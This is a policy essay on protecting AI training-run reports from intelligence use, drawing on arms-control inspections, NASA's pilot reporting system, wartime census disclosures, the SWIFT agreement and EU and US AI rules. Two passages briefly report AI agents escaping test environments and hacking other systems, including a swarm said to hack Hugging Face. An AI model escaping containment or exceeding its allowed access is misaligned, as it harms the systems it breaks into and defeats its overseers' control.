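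If the inspected state moves its leader's bodyguards out of the buildings that inspectors visit, the secrets are worth only 25*p*. The upper limit then rises to 0.8, and any level of inspection between 0.6 and 0.8 will work. If inspections revealed no secrets at all, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the inspected state could safely accept as much inspection as necessary.

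Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and which spies could count in the dockyards. They failed to agree on limits for aircraft and armies, which would have required inspections. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how few supplies it had. In the 1980s, the United States proposed letting inspectors visit Soviet missile facilities at any time, then realised that it could not accept such visits itself. In 1987, the two countries agreed on narrower inspections, including a sensor at one factory that could detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

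A sceptic can reply that any government with something to hide will cite security concerns, and that domestic politics wrecked many of these talks. Coe and Vaynman answer that politicians could attack the agreements at home because safe inspections were too weak to satisfy them. This claim is harder to prove than the battleship case. Their theory also suggests a remedy, a neutral inspector who reports only whether a state is complying. They concede that this fails if one side can infiltrate the inspectorate, as the United States reportedly did with UNSCOM.

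### Secrecy that protects informants

An inspectorate also has to persuade governments to share what their own spies know. A government that tells the world about a hidden reactor may reveal the satellite or agent that found it. Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that fear of such exposure keeps states silent, and that an international body can help by examining the intelligence and acting on it without publishing it. They compiled data on intelligence disclosures and examined all known cases of nuclear proliferation. They found that after the IAEA became better able to protect intelligence, member states shared more of it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell.

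The first result is more convincing than the second, since the number of secret facilities could also have fallen because the Cold War had ended or because Iraq's defeat frightened other governments. Carnegie and Carson acknowledge two drawbacks. States that supply intelligence gain quiet influence over the agency, and secrecy conflicts with the openness that international bodies are supposed to show. Hibbs (2012), in *Intel Inside*, complained that specialists had spent a decade changing the IAEA's inspection system without explaining the changes even to its member states.

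Their finding concerns governments that inform on other countries, where secrecy protects the informant. For training runs, it suggests that an intelligence service that had noticed a dangerous run abroad would be more willing to warn a custodian that could keep the source secret. It does not show that a lab would reveal more about its own work, and a lab might reveal less to a custodian that was receiving secret accusations from the lab's rivals.

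### Iran's suspension of inspections in 2025

Iran is a test case for both arguments. Under a 2015 nuclear deal with the United States and other powers, inspectors closely monitored Iran's reactors and uranium enrichment plants, but not the military bases where it had reportedly tested explosives. Coe and Vaynman thought this was a sensible bargain, since monitoring civilian plants posed little risk to Iran, while visits to bases might have revealed targets to the United States. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to restrict inspectors in 2021.

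On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's governing board declared that Iran had broken its obligations. Israel attacked the next day, bombing nuclear sites and killing scientists, and on 22 June American forces struck Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. Iran's parliament voted three days later to suspend cooperation with the agency, and the president put the law into force on 2 July. Under the law, any inspection needed the approval of Iran's Supreme National Security Council.

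Iranian officials and media alleged that the agency had passed confidential information to Israel, including the names of scientists, and that its critical report had given Israel a pretext. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, rejected the accusation. He said the report was no basis for military action and inspectors had found no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb. Iran did not publicly prove that the agency had leaked anything, and the attackers had other sources. Western intelligence agencies had discovered Fordow by 2009, before any inspector had entered it.

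The suspension partly fits Coe and Vaynman's theory, because Iran denied inspectors access once it believed that its enemies were exploiting what inspectors saw. But the attacks hit the civilian plants that Coe and Vaynman had considered safe to open. The timing also makes it hard to isolate the effect of the alleged spying, since a country whose plants have just been bombed has good reason to hide what survived, even from inspectors who keep every secret. The suspension seriously weakened safety oversight, because the agency could no longer confirm the location of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. A plan to resume inspections, agreed in Cairo that September, collapsed in November.

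Carnegie and Carson's finding helps explain why Iran distrusted the agency. In 2008 inspectors questioned Iran about documents that pointed to weapons research, but could not give Iran copies of many of them because the governments that supplied the documents wanted to protect their sources. This secrecy got the agency evidence it would not otherwise have had, but it also let Iran portray the inspectors as working for its enemies.

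### The US-China dialogue on AI

The United States and China have begun to exchange information about AI without inspections. In May 2026 their delegations discussed best practices to keep criminals and terrorists from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). China then confirmed that the two governments would hold a dialogue (Xinhua, 2026, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*). On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. The talks did not cover chip export controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

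Days later Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president, met in Washington and agreed to the dialogue and a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where China writes "AI". Both governments promise to "exchange views on risks and benefits", and neither mentions training runs.

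In November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary did not list these subjects. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* adds that neither government had said who would staff the channel, which incidents it would cover or what should happen after an alert. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, suggested starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive.

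The two governments could agree on this much because each decides what to send, and neither has accepted a limit on its models that the other would need to verify. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, says that an alert system does not require the two sides to trust each other first. But it does require someone to answer, and when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

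In July 2026 a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Suppose a similar swarm broke into a bank in Shanghai. Chinese officials would see an attack from American computers and might think the NSA had ordered it. A useful alert would include the time the attack began, the addresses it came from, a way to block it and a statement that no official had ordered it. It could omit the number of chips and the training method. Chinese officials would still learn that an American lab had a model able to break into banks, and their analysts could keep studying the attack long after the bank had recovered.

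Washington can send such an alert only if the lab tells it what happened. Lim and Kok point out that the plans do not yet involve private companies. A lab that already worries about the NSA reading its reports would also have to consider that a summary might reach Beijing. Even American competitors have little trust in each other. Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (*AISN #82*, 2026).

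If the two countries later wanted to limit training runs, they would face the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe. A large data centre, like a battleship, takes a long time to build and is visible to satellites. But the work its chips do, like that of an aircraft factory, can switch from civilian to military without any outward sign. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) notes that states want to restrain the military uses of such technology while keeping its valuable civilian ones. An inspector might have to examine a lab's records to tell a training run from ordinary service to customers, and would learn about the lab's methods in the process, unless technical proofs could confirm the limit while revealing less.

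### The facts that would help a rival most

The most valuable fact a rival could learn about a training run is probably a weakness in the lab's security, because a spy who uses it to copy the weights gets the finished model. The cluster of 20,000 chips described earlier needs 145 days for a run of 10^26 operations, or about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, a thief would save about $139 million in computing alone, and much more if the lab had spent years on failed experiments first.

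If a rival learned a training method that halved the computation, it could train an equally good model in 73 days, or in 145 days with 10,000 chips. For a Chinese lab that cannot buy enough advanced chips, that would be like doubling its supply. On 8 September 2026 the NSA and two other US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to train their own models on the output of American ones. China called the accusation groundless. A test report that explained how a lab detects such copying would help a company avoid detection.

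The total number of operations and the dates of a run are less useful to a Chinese lab, although they can show how little computing power a leading model needs. An inspector checking a limit on training compute would want those figures, but would not need the security weaknesses or most of the methods. An American lab might therefore be able to prove it was complying without revealing its most valuable secrets. A Chinese lab would find this harder, because American analysts could use the same figures to estimate its number of chips and look for smuggled ones.

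## Three attempts to wall off sensitive data: aviation, census and bank transfers

UNMOVIC's inspectors worked in Iraq too briefly to give their one-way rule on intelligence a long test. The aviation, census and banking cases cover longer periods. American pilots have reported their own mistakes to NASA since 1976, out of reach of the regulator that could ground them. The US Census Bureau promised secrecy in 1940 but gave names and addresses to the Secret Service in 1943. The US Treasury began searching records of European bank transfers soon after the attacks of September 2001, at first in secret. Since 2010 it has done so under an agreement that allows searches only for counterterrorism.

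### A regulator that pilots would not talk to

On 1 December 1974, TWA flight 514 flew into a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* recounts that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks before and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but nobody warned TWA's. According to *Secret is safe*, published by the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), United had also told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, which didn't know what to do with the information.

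The FAA started a reporting programme in spring 1975. It offered not to punish people who reported incidents promptly, except in serious cases such as crimes, accidents and gross negligence, but most aviation organisations opposed the programme. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, traces their distrust partly to the FAA's earlier collection of near-collision reports, which ran from 1968 to 1971. The agency at first promised immunity to people who reported. It withdrew the promise after about a year, and so few people kept reporting that it abandoned the effort. Pilots and others who had supplied data also believed that the FAA had manipulated some of it and left some out.

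The Air Line Pilots Association, a union, told the FAA that any reporting system would need to send its reports to someone other than the FAA. Reynard explains in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that people hesitate to describe their own errors to an authority that can discipline or fine them. The FAA then asked NASA to run the system. NASA already had researchers studying human error in aviation, and it had no power to punish pilots. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System, which Reynard directed, opened on 15 April 1976.

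AOPA says the FAA's programme received no reports in its first six months, while Eisenbraun writes that the number rose about tenfold when NASA took over. Both can be true if some reports arrived in the second half of the FAA's year. NASA was soon getting more than 5,000 reports a year, although the system's designers had expected 2,000.

The change of custodian is the most likely reason for the increase, since the FAA had already offered to waive punishment in 1975. But the main pilots' and controllers' organisations also agreed to recommend the system to their members, after the FAA dropped airlines' names and aircraft models from the database. Their support probably brought in many reports. That support was partly a result of NASA's arrival, because most of these organisations had opposed the programme when the FAA ran it alone.

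### How a report loses its name

A pilot can file a report online or on paper. The top of the form, called the identification strip, holds the pilot's name and contact details. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days, and an analyst may phone the pilot to clarify something. NASA then sends the date-stamped strip back to the pilot as a receipt and keeps no copy. Analysts also delete anything else that could identify a person or a company, so an airport may appear in the database only as "ZZZ". Finally, NASA destroys the original report.

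The rules forbid analysts from checking a pilot's story with anyone else, so the database consists of unverified accounts, but the FAA can still act on them. Eisenbraun describes a pilot who flew towards Las Vegas on a moonless night. Controllers told him he could descend to 3,500 feet, then gave him a heading over ground where the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. Another pilot had already reported the same problem. NASA told the FAA, which changed its procedures at Las Vegas. The FAA needed to know the place and the instruction to fix the problem, but not the pilots' names.

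The FAA's guidance to pilots, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), says that the FAA will not ask NASA for information that might identify people in a report, and that NASA will not release it. A federal regulation also forbids the FAA to use a report, "or information derived therefrom", to punish anyone. Without that phrase, an inspector could treat a report as a tip, find a witness or a radar recording, and build a case without citing the report. The FAA can still investigate violations it discovers independently.

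Even then, the pilot may escape a penalty. The FAA may record a violation but will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident and did not show that the pilot was unqualified;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules during the previous five years;
- the pilot can prove that he or she reported the incident to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot should have noticed it.

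Suppose radar shows on 3 June that an airliner has climbed 500 feet too high because the captain misheard a number. If she reports this to NASA by 13 June, the strip NASA returns proves that she filed the report, and she keeps flying. If the FAA records a violation for this mistake and she makes a similar one two years later, it can suspend her licence even if she reports the second mistake.

Reynard writes that a reporting system might conceivably work without this waiver, but that the ban on using the reports is essential. In AOPA's *ADIZ vs. ASRS*, a pilots' lawyer worried about the waiver and described a man who flew into the air defence zone around Washington without the required clearance. He had reported the flight to NASA in time, but the National Transportation Safety Board, which hears pilots' appeals, upheld a 30-day suspension because it did not consider his conduct inadvertent,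 as the waiver requires. He had cited the report himself to claim the waiver; NASA had not disclosed it.

NASA passes on two kinds of report with the names attached. Reports of crimes go to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents go to the Safety Board and the FAA. NASA tells the people who filed them that it has done so. The regulations define what counts as an accident, so a pilot can usually tell before filing whether the report will stay anonymous.

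### The FAA's attempt to end the waiver

In March 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, announced that he would abolish the waiver. At the time, a single report protected its author and everyone else involved in the incident. Bond said the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, and that the waiver had blocked another 116, about a quarter of the total. He added that at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to breaking a rule.

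Bond's plan would have kept the reports secret, but people who already distrusted the FAA missed this. The president of the Air Line Pilots Association warned that nobody would describe an incident in detail if the FAA could then build a case from the description, which Bond's plan would still not have allowed.

John Winant, who chaired the reporting system's advisory committee of aviation organisations and government agencies, testified to Congress against the change. John Burton, who led the responsible subcommittee in the House of Representatives, checked Bond's evidence. He found that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA did not, or could not, query NASA within the 45 days allowed, and he attributed another 40% to the FAA's own equipment or procedures. Facing a second hearing, Bond compromised. From July 1979 the waiver covered only the person who reported, and only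 once (the five-year limit came later). The FAA also wrote its ban on using the reports into federal regulations.

The FAA had wanted to punish more pilots, and the narrower waiver let it do so without learning who had written to NASA. Reynard thought the compromise had probably saved the system, because a broader waiver would eventually have provoked the FAA into ending it.

NASA received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023. By April 2026 the total had passed 2.3 million, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). Some of the increase comes from airlines forwarding copies of reports from their internal programmes, so it overstates how much trust has grown. The content of the reports is better evidence of trust. Reynard found that more than 70% of the first 297,000 reports described human error, and most writers were frank about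 their own.

The FAA wrote in 2021 that NASA had never breached the system's confidentiality. Both agencies have an interest in saying so, but a leak that led to a penalty would be hard to hide, because the pilot would see the evidence and a union lawyer would ask where the FAA got it.

### The promise of 1940

The Census Bureau, part of the Commerce Department, counts the American population every ten years. Federal law had protected people's answers since 1910. Before the 1940 census, President Franklin Roosevelt issued a proclamation assuring people that answering could not harm them. Census takers then recorded the names, addresses, race and birthplaces of about 132 million people.

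In February 1942, two months after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt authorised the army to remove people from areas it considered sensitive. The government imprisoned about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry, most of them American citizens. In 2000 the historian Margo Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer found that the Census Bureau had helped by supplying block-by-block figures on where Japanese Americans lived in California and six other states.

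The tables contained no names. Kenneth Prewitt, who directed the bureau when this came to light and apologised for it, explains in LAist's *Yes, The Census Bureau Helped Make The Japanese American Internment Possible* that the tables showed officials which blocks to go to. If a city has 1,000 blocks and the tables show that nine in ten of its Japanese American residents live in 30 of them, soldiers can find most of those people by searching 3% of the city. A rule that covers only individual records gives little protection to a group that lives close together.

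### Names for the Secret Service

On 27 March 1942 Congress also removed the protection for individual records. Section 1402 of the *Second War Powers Act* (text reproduced by the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee) let the Secretary of Commerce give any record held by his department to any federal agency whose head asked in writing "for use in connection with the conduct of the war". Anderson and Seltzer say the Census Bureau helped lobby Congress for the act, the Los Angeles Times (2007) reported.

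The new rules were stricter than a simple repeal. In May 1942 Roosevelt ordered agencies to name the official who would use the data and to explain how it would help the war effort. They could use it only for the purpose in the request and show it only to people the request covered. Misuse was a felony, punishable by up to two years in prison. On paper, these rules limited use more tightly than the confidentiality clause behind the 2023 reports on AI training, which restricts only disclosure. But the agencies described their own purposes, and only the Commerce Secretary, who sat in the same cabinet as many of those asking, had to approve them. No court took part, and nobody had to tell the people whose answers the bureau released.

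On 4 August 1943 the Treasury Secretary, Henry Morgenthau, asked for the names and locations of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. The Secret Service, then part of the Treasury, was investigating a threat from March 1942, when a Japanese American man on a train to an internment camp told another passenger that they ought to have the courage to kill President Roosevelt. By the time of the request, the man had spent time in hospital with schizophrenia. The Census Bureau supplied the list within seven days, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II*.

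Anderson and Seltzer discovered this in 2007, after the bureau had denied for decades that it released names. The bureau had no record of the request, but they found the memos in the files of the Commerce Department's chief clerk, who handled such requests under the 1942 act. The paperwork that should have limited the release of data did not prevent this disclosure, but historians were able to use it to prove the disclosure 64 years later.

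The memos cover only the Washington area. Seltzer argued that the bureaucracy had probably done this before because it answered in a week. That is plausible, but the files contain no other request for the names of Japanese Americans. They mention five later requests about other people from law enforcement or surveillance agencies, including the FBI. Anderson and Seltzer could not tell whether the Secret Service had watched anyone on the list.

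### Companies' answers and later response rates

The 1942 act covered companies as well as households. Anderson and Seltzer trace the protection of business data back to the late nineteenth century and show that section 1402 overrode it. Company returns resemble training-run reports more than household forms do, because a firm can lose money if a regulator or competitor reads them. Anderson told Scientific American that a company whose economic survey ended up with the government's antitrust lawyers would not supply the same information next time.

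Congress repealed section 1402 in March 1947, but business data soon needed more protection. In *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* (1961), the Supreme Court ruled that the Federal Trade Commission could demand the copies of census forms that companies had kept in their own files. The Commission could therefore read what companies had told the Census Bureau, even though the Bureau had released nothing. Congress extended legal protection to those copies the following year.

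Later response rates are weak evidence of whether the wartime disclosures discouraged people from responding. In 1970, when the bureau first conducted the census mainly by post, 78% of households returned their forms. The share had fallen to 65% by 1990 and stayed near two-thirds in 2000, 2010 and 2020. The decline came before Anderson and Seltzer published their findings, and the national rate did not fall noticeably afterwards.

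But answering is compulsory, and census takers visit households that do not reply. A national average can also hide a strong reaction in a small group. Japanese Americans make up less than half a percent of the population, so if all of them had refused to answer in 2010, the national rate would have fallen by less than half a percentage point. The public could not have reacted in 1943, because nobody outside the government knew. Statements from 2007 are more direct evidence. Hussam Ayloush of the Council on American-Islamic Relations told the Los Angeles Times that many Muslim and Arab Americans already suspected federal officials of violating their privacy.

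### Subpoenas for bank messages

SWIFT, a bank-owned cooperative in Belgium, carries the messages banks send one another to move money. A typical message gives the names of the sender and recipient, their account numbers and the amount. Soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury began to demand these messages through administrative subpoenas, which an agency can issue without a judge's approval. SWIFT stored copies of all its messages at a centre in Virginia, so the subpoenas also covered transfers between European banks.

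The New York Times exposed the programme in June 2006 and reported that the CIA ran it under the Treasury's oversight. SWIFT had negotiated limits on it. The Treasury agreed to search the data only for terrorism, to accept an outside auditor and to let SWIFT's representatives stop a search. But both the programme and its limits were secret, so the limits could not reassure bank customers. European privacy regulators concluded that year that SWIFT had broken data protection law.

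SWIFT then reorganised its network, partly to meet European concerns, and from the start of 2010 it kept messages between European banks on servers in Europe. American subpoenas no longer reached those messages, so the Treasury needed Europe's consent to get them. EU governments signed a temporary agreement on 30 November 2009, one day before a new treaty gave the European Parliament a veto over such deals. The Parliament vetoed the agreement on 11 February 2010, by 378 votes to 196.

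The two sides signed a second agreement on 28 June, and this time the Parliament approved it. It took effect in August, with these safeguards:

- SWIFT may send data only after Europol, the EU's police agency, has confirmed that the Treasury's request is necessary for fighting terrorism and as narrow as possible.
- Treasury analysts may search the data only for terrorism and its financing. They need evidence that the person they are looking for has a link to terrorism, and they may not trawl the data for suspicious patterns.
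- Overseers, including one appointed by the EU, can examine searches as they happen and block them.
- The Treasury must delete messages it has not extracted in a search within five years.

European governments also get something back, because the Treasury passes them leads and runs searches at their request.

### What the inspectors found

The Joint Supervisory Body, a panel of national data protection officials, inspected Europol's work and reported in March 2011. According to The European Citizen (2012), a blog on EU politics, the panel found the Treasury's requests too abstract for anyone to properly verify whether they met the agreement's conditions. Treasury officials had given Europol some of their reasons only orally, so the inspectors could not check those either.

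A separate EU review team nevertheless concluded that both sides had implemented all the relevant parts of the agreement, according to EDRi's *Implementation of the SWIFT agreement under review*. The findings are compatible because Europol received and approved requests, as the agreement required, but the requests contained too little information for it to judge them.

More detailed requests could solve only part of this. The Treasury cannot know in advance which of next month's transfers will involve a terrorist, so it asks for large blocks of messages and searches them later. Statewatch's *Terrorist Finance Tracking Program (TFTP) Agreement* quotes the supervisory body, which described a "massive, regular, data transfer" and a "clear tension" between narrow requests and a programme of this kind. In 2013, according to Statewatch's *Implementation of the Terrorist Finance Tracking Program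 (TFTP) Agreement*, the body added that the data mostly concerned people who were not suspects, and left legislators to decide whether that was proportionate.

By 2019 Europol had improved. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who had taken over the inspections, examined the six most recent requests, which covered August 2018 to January 2019 (EDPS 2019). A request a month suggests that data flowed almost continuously. eucrim's *Compliance with Terrorist Finance Tracking Programme Agreement* reports that the inspectors found Europol verified the requests well and paid close attention to detail, and that they made eight recommendations.

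These inspections looked only at what Europol did before the data left Europe. Most of the protection has to come afterwards, at the Treasury, where analysts search the messages. The EU relies there on the overseers and on joint reviews with American officials. In its report on one such review, the European Commission (2012) acknowledged that the reviewers were not given some documents because the programme was so sensitive. They also did not check the search logs, and relied largely on written answers and conversations with Treasury staff. Their favourable conclusions are therefore weaker evidence than the 2019 inspection, in which inspectors read Europol's own assessment of each request.

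The European Citizen also doubted that Europol could be as impartial as a court, because Europol benefits from leads found in the data. If it refuses a request, it may lose information that its own investigators want.

### The NSA and the same network

In September 2013 news organisations reported, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had targeted SWIFT's network directly. If so, the agency had another way to get the messages, one that bypassed Europol, the overseers and the restriction to terrorism investigations. In October the European Parliament voted 280 to 254 to ask for the agreement to be suspended. The vote did not bind the European Commission, which said it had found no evidence of a breach and left the agreement in force.

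Both institutions had reasonable arguments. The agreement governs the data that SWIFT supplies to the Treasury, and no evidence showed that the Treasury had misused that data. But Europeans had accepted the agreement because they thought it controlled what the United States could learn about their payments. Section 702 creates the same weakness in any firewall around cloud providers' reports.

Banks kept using SWIFT, which had no rival of comparable reach. Russia began building its own messaging system in 2014, after Western politicians called for expelling its banks from the network. Like many foreign customers of American cloud providers, Russia had reason to fear being cut off as well as being watched.

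### Why NASA's barrier held and the census barrier fell

| | Aviation reports | 1940 census | Bank transfers since 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custodian | NASA, which cannot punish pilots | The Census Bureau, inside the Commerce Department | SWIFT, then the US Treasury |
| Bar on other uses | A regulation and the removal of names | A law, which Congress suspended in 1942 | An agreement that limits searches to terrorism |
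| Who checks | NASA, with advice from pilots' groups | From 1942, the Commerce Secretary | Europol, overseers and joint reviews |
| Result of pressure | The FAA narrowed the waiver but left the secrecy alone | The bureau gave names to the Secret Service | The agreement survived a call for its suspension |
| Response | More than 2.3 million reports | No visible fall in national response rates after the 2000 and 2007 findings | SWIFT moved data to Europe, and the EU negotiated new terms |

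The biggest difference is that NASA gets rid of the names of people who file reports. If it holds each name for two weeks and receives 10,000 reports a month, then at any moment it can identify who filed about 4,700 reports, or 0.2% of all those it has received. If Congress repealed every protection, the FAA could get only those names. The Census Bureau still had the names of 132 million people in 1942, so one section of a new law was enough to expose all of them.

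NASA could remove names from the reports because nobody needed them for safety. Its scientists also used the reports as rare evidence of how pilots make mistakes, but that research worked just as well without names. The FAA even pays for the system that withholds names from it, because it still gets the warnings about runways and procedures. The Treasury, by contrast, needs names to search bank transfers for terrorists. Europe could not remove them without ending the programme, so it has to supervise the people who can read them.

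Pilots could also defend their barrier. They had unions, a seat on the advisory committee and allies in Congress, and they could stop reporting. Japanese Americans in 1942 had no such means of defense, because they had already answered the census, the government was imprisoning many of them, and those in Washington never learned of the list. Europeans gained leverage over the Treasury only when SWIFT moved the data to Europe, where they could stop the supply.

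But the census faced a far harder test. The FAA wanted more suspensions and fines in 1979, while the officials who asked for census data in 1942 and 1943 said they were protecting the country in a war. NASA has never publicly had to refuse such a demand, and its exception for crimes would let it hand over many of the reports a security agency might want. A training-run report would attract much stronger pressure than a pilot's account of a missed altitude. Security agencies want to know which lab is training a model and how many chips it has, and a safety official can do little with a report that omits the lab's name.

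## Ways to keep training-run reports from intelligence use

The European Union already requires AI developers to report their largest models. Its AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", a danger serious enough to affect the whole European market. That threshold is a tenth of the usual American one. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the EU threshold or learning that it will.

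The lab in Lyon knows the size of its run when it signs for the chips on 1 March, so its notification is due by 15 March. That is before training begins, and the run would pass 10^25 operations only about two weeks into its 174 days. Under the American proposal of 2024, the cloud provider would have reported the run at almost the same time. In Europe the lab writes the notification itself, and it can argue that its model is harmless despite its size.

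The notification only has to show that the model meets the threshold. The developer must also keep technical documentation, including the total operations, time and energy used in training, and give it to the Commission's AI Office or a national regulator on request. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, restrict its sale and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

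The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so a lab that keeps a powerful model for its own staff may never have to notify anyone. The America First Policy Institute found the same gap in the American order.

### Whether a spy service could obtain a notification

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national regulators and anyone else who applies the law to keep what they learn confidential. They may ask only for information that is strictly necessary, and they must delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose. The confidentiality clause covering the American survey of 2024 did not require deletion.

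Article 78 does not expressly forbid intelligence use, although its duty to delete data implies some limit on purpose. European competition law sets a clearer limit, since the Commission may use information it collects in an antitrust investigation only for the original purpose. Article 2 of the AI Act also says that the Act does not affect member states' national security powers, whichever body exercises them.

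The Commission's copy of a notification is fairly safe from national intelligence agencies. EU treaties protect the Commission's archives from national authorities, and its officials have a duty of professional secrecy. But Article 78 allows officials to exchange information and issue warnings. If the Commission warned the French government about a dangerous model, the government could pass the warning to its intelligence agencies.

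A national regulator's copy of the documentation is more exposed. Where an intelligence service can demand records from other public bodies, it could argue that the AI Act does not affect that power. The regulator could reply that it must still comply with Article 78. The EU's highest court has held that governments cannot avoid EU law merely by citing national security, but those cases concerned data from telephone and internet companies, not a regulator's files. A service could therefore probably obtain the regulator's copy lawfully in some member states. It could also use its national powers against the developer, which has the original figures.

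These rules do not bind American agencies, which could try to intercept the Commission's communications as foreign intelligence.

### Which developers cooperate

In August 2025 the Commission published a list of the first signatories of its code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. No Chinese developer was on the list, though Alibaba and DeepSeek have the same legal duties as the signatories if they put a large enough model on the European market.

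The notifications can give officials information that companies rarely publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that training compute was among the subjects developers were most secretive about. The average openness score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in the 2025 index, which was the first to include Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI.

By mid-October 2026 the Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the research exemption covers the tests.

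Full answers would show where each lab's containment had failed, which could help a spy more than knowing the total compute would. Both companies had signed the code and revealed the incidents, so the inquiries may also lead a competitor to conclude that it is safer to reveal less.

### A legal limit on use

A law could forbid anyone to use training-run reports for intelligence. It would have to cover conclusions drawn from a report as well as the report itself, as the rule on American pilots' reports does. The custodian would also need to log everyone who reads the reports, and an inspector or court would need access to that log.

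Such a law would do little to hinder safety officials, because they would still see every field of the report. It would need an exception letting them warn counterintelligence officers if someone was stealing a model. Congress could pass the law without waiting for new technology, but the two most detailed American proposals of 2026 focus on other protections.

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) is a draft bill for developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, so a lab could not avoid the threshold by splitting its work into two runs. A developer would have 15 days to tell CAISI about a serious incident, such as the theft of its model weights. Companies with more than $500 million in revenue would also get a confidential channel for reporting dangers from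 their internal use of models. The reporting section does not require advance notice of a training run. The Institute for Law & AI described the bill as a discussion draft that had not yet been introduced.

Under the draft, CAISI could not publish information a company gave it without the company's consent, and no federal, state or local government could use the information "to regulate an activity of such entity". The limit on use would protect a company from its regulator, but it would not stop an intelligence agency from using the information only to study the lab, because that is not regulation. The limit also fits poorly with another part of the draft, under which CAISI must refer problems found in audits for enforcement.

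Obernolte and Trahan would limit access to incident and risk reports to staff with "a specific need to know". An official could decide that an analyst who follows AI labs has such a need. The confidentiality clause is also in a section that would expire after three years and does not require CAISI to destroy its records. Other trade secret laws would still restrict publication, but they might not restrict sharing between agencies.

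*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes collecting more information. It covers companies that have started a training run of at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. They would report quarterly on how much of their research AI does, and report any major change within four business days. The reports would be confidential and exempt from freedom-of-information requests, but the proposal doesn't limit their use for intelligence. Companies could not be punished for a truthful disclosure alone, which addresses the fear of regulators.

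Any legal limit can fail in an emergency, when officials have the strongest reason to set it aside. Lawmakers could adapt ARI's proposed procedure for emergency orders against dangerous models. Under that proposal, a senior official could halt a model at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. An intelligence agency could likewise get a report for 72 hours but would then have to justify its access to a judge. Unlike a halt, which can be reversed by restarting the model, this access could not be fully undone, because analysts would remember what they had read.

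Congress can also repeal the limit, as it did with census secrecy in 1942. Even while the limit is in force, a breach would be hard to discover, because a lab would probably never see an intelligence assessment based on its report.

### A civilian or independent custodian

Keeping the reports in a body without intelligence duties would make them somewhat harder for intelligence analysts to get. CAISI is a civilian agency, but under the draft bill it would also study foreign competitors' AI systems and compare their progress with that of American labs. It would consult the intelligence agencies on how to evaluate models, and it could send its assessments directly to the National Security Council. State attorneys general could also choose to receive the incident reports. They might act on a warning that federal officials ignored, but every additional office that kept copies would increase the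 risk of theft.

ARI's blueprint would allow the reports to go to a single authority, such as the Commerce Department, or to several federal bodies. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on an ARI framework in October. At the time, a task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with developers.

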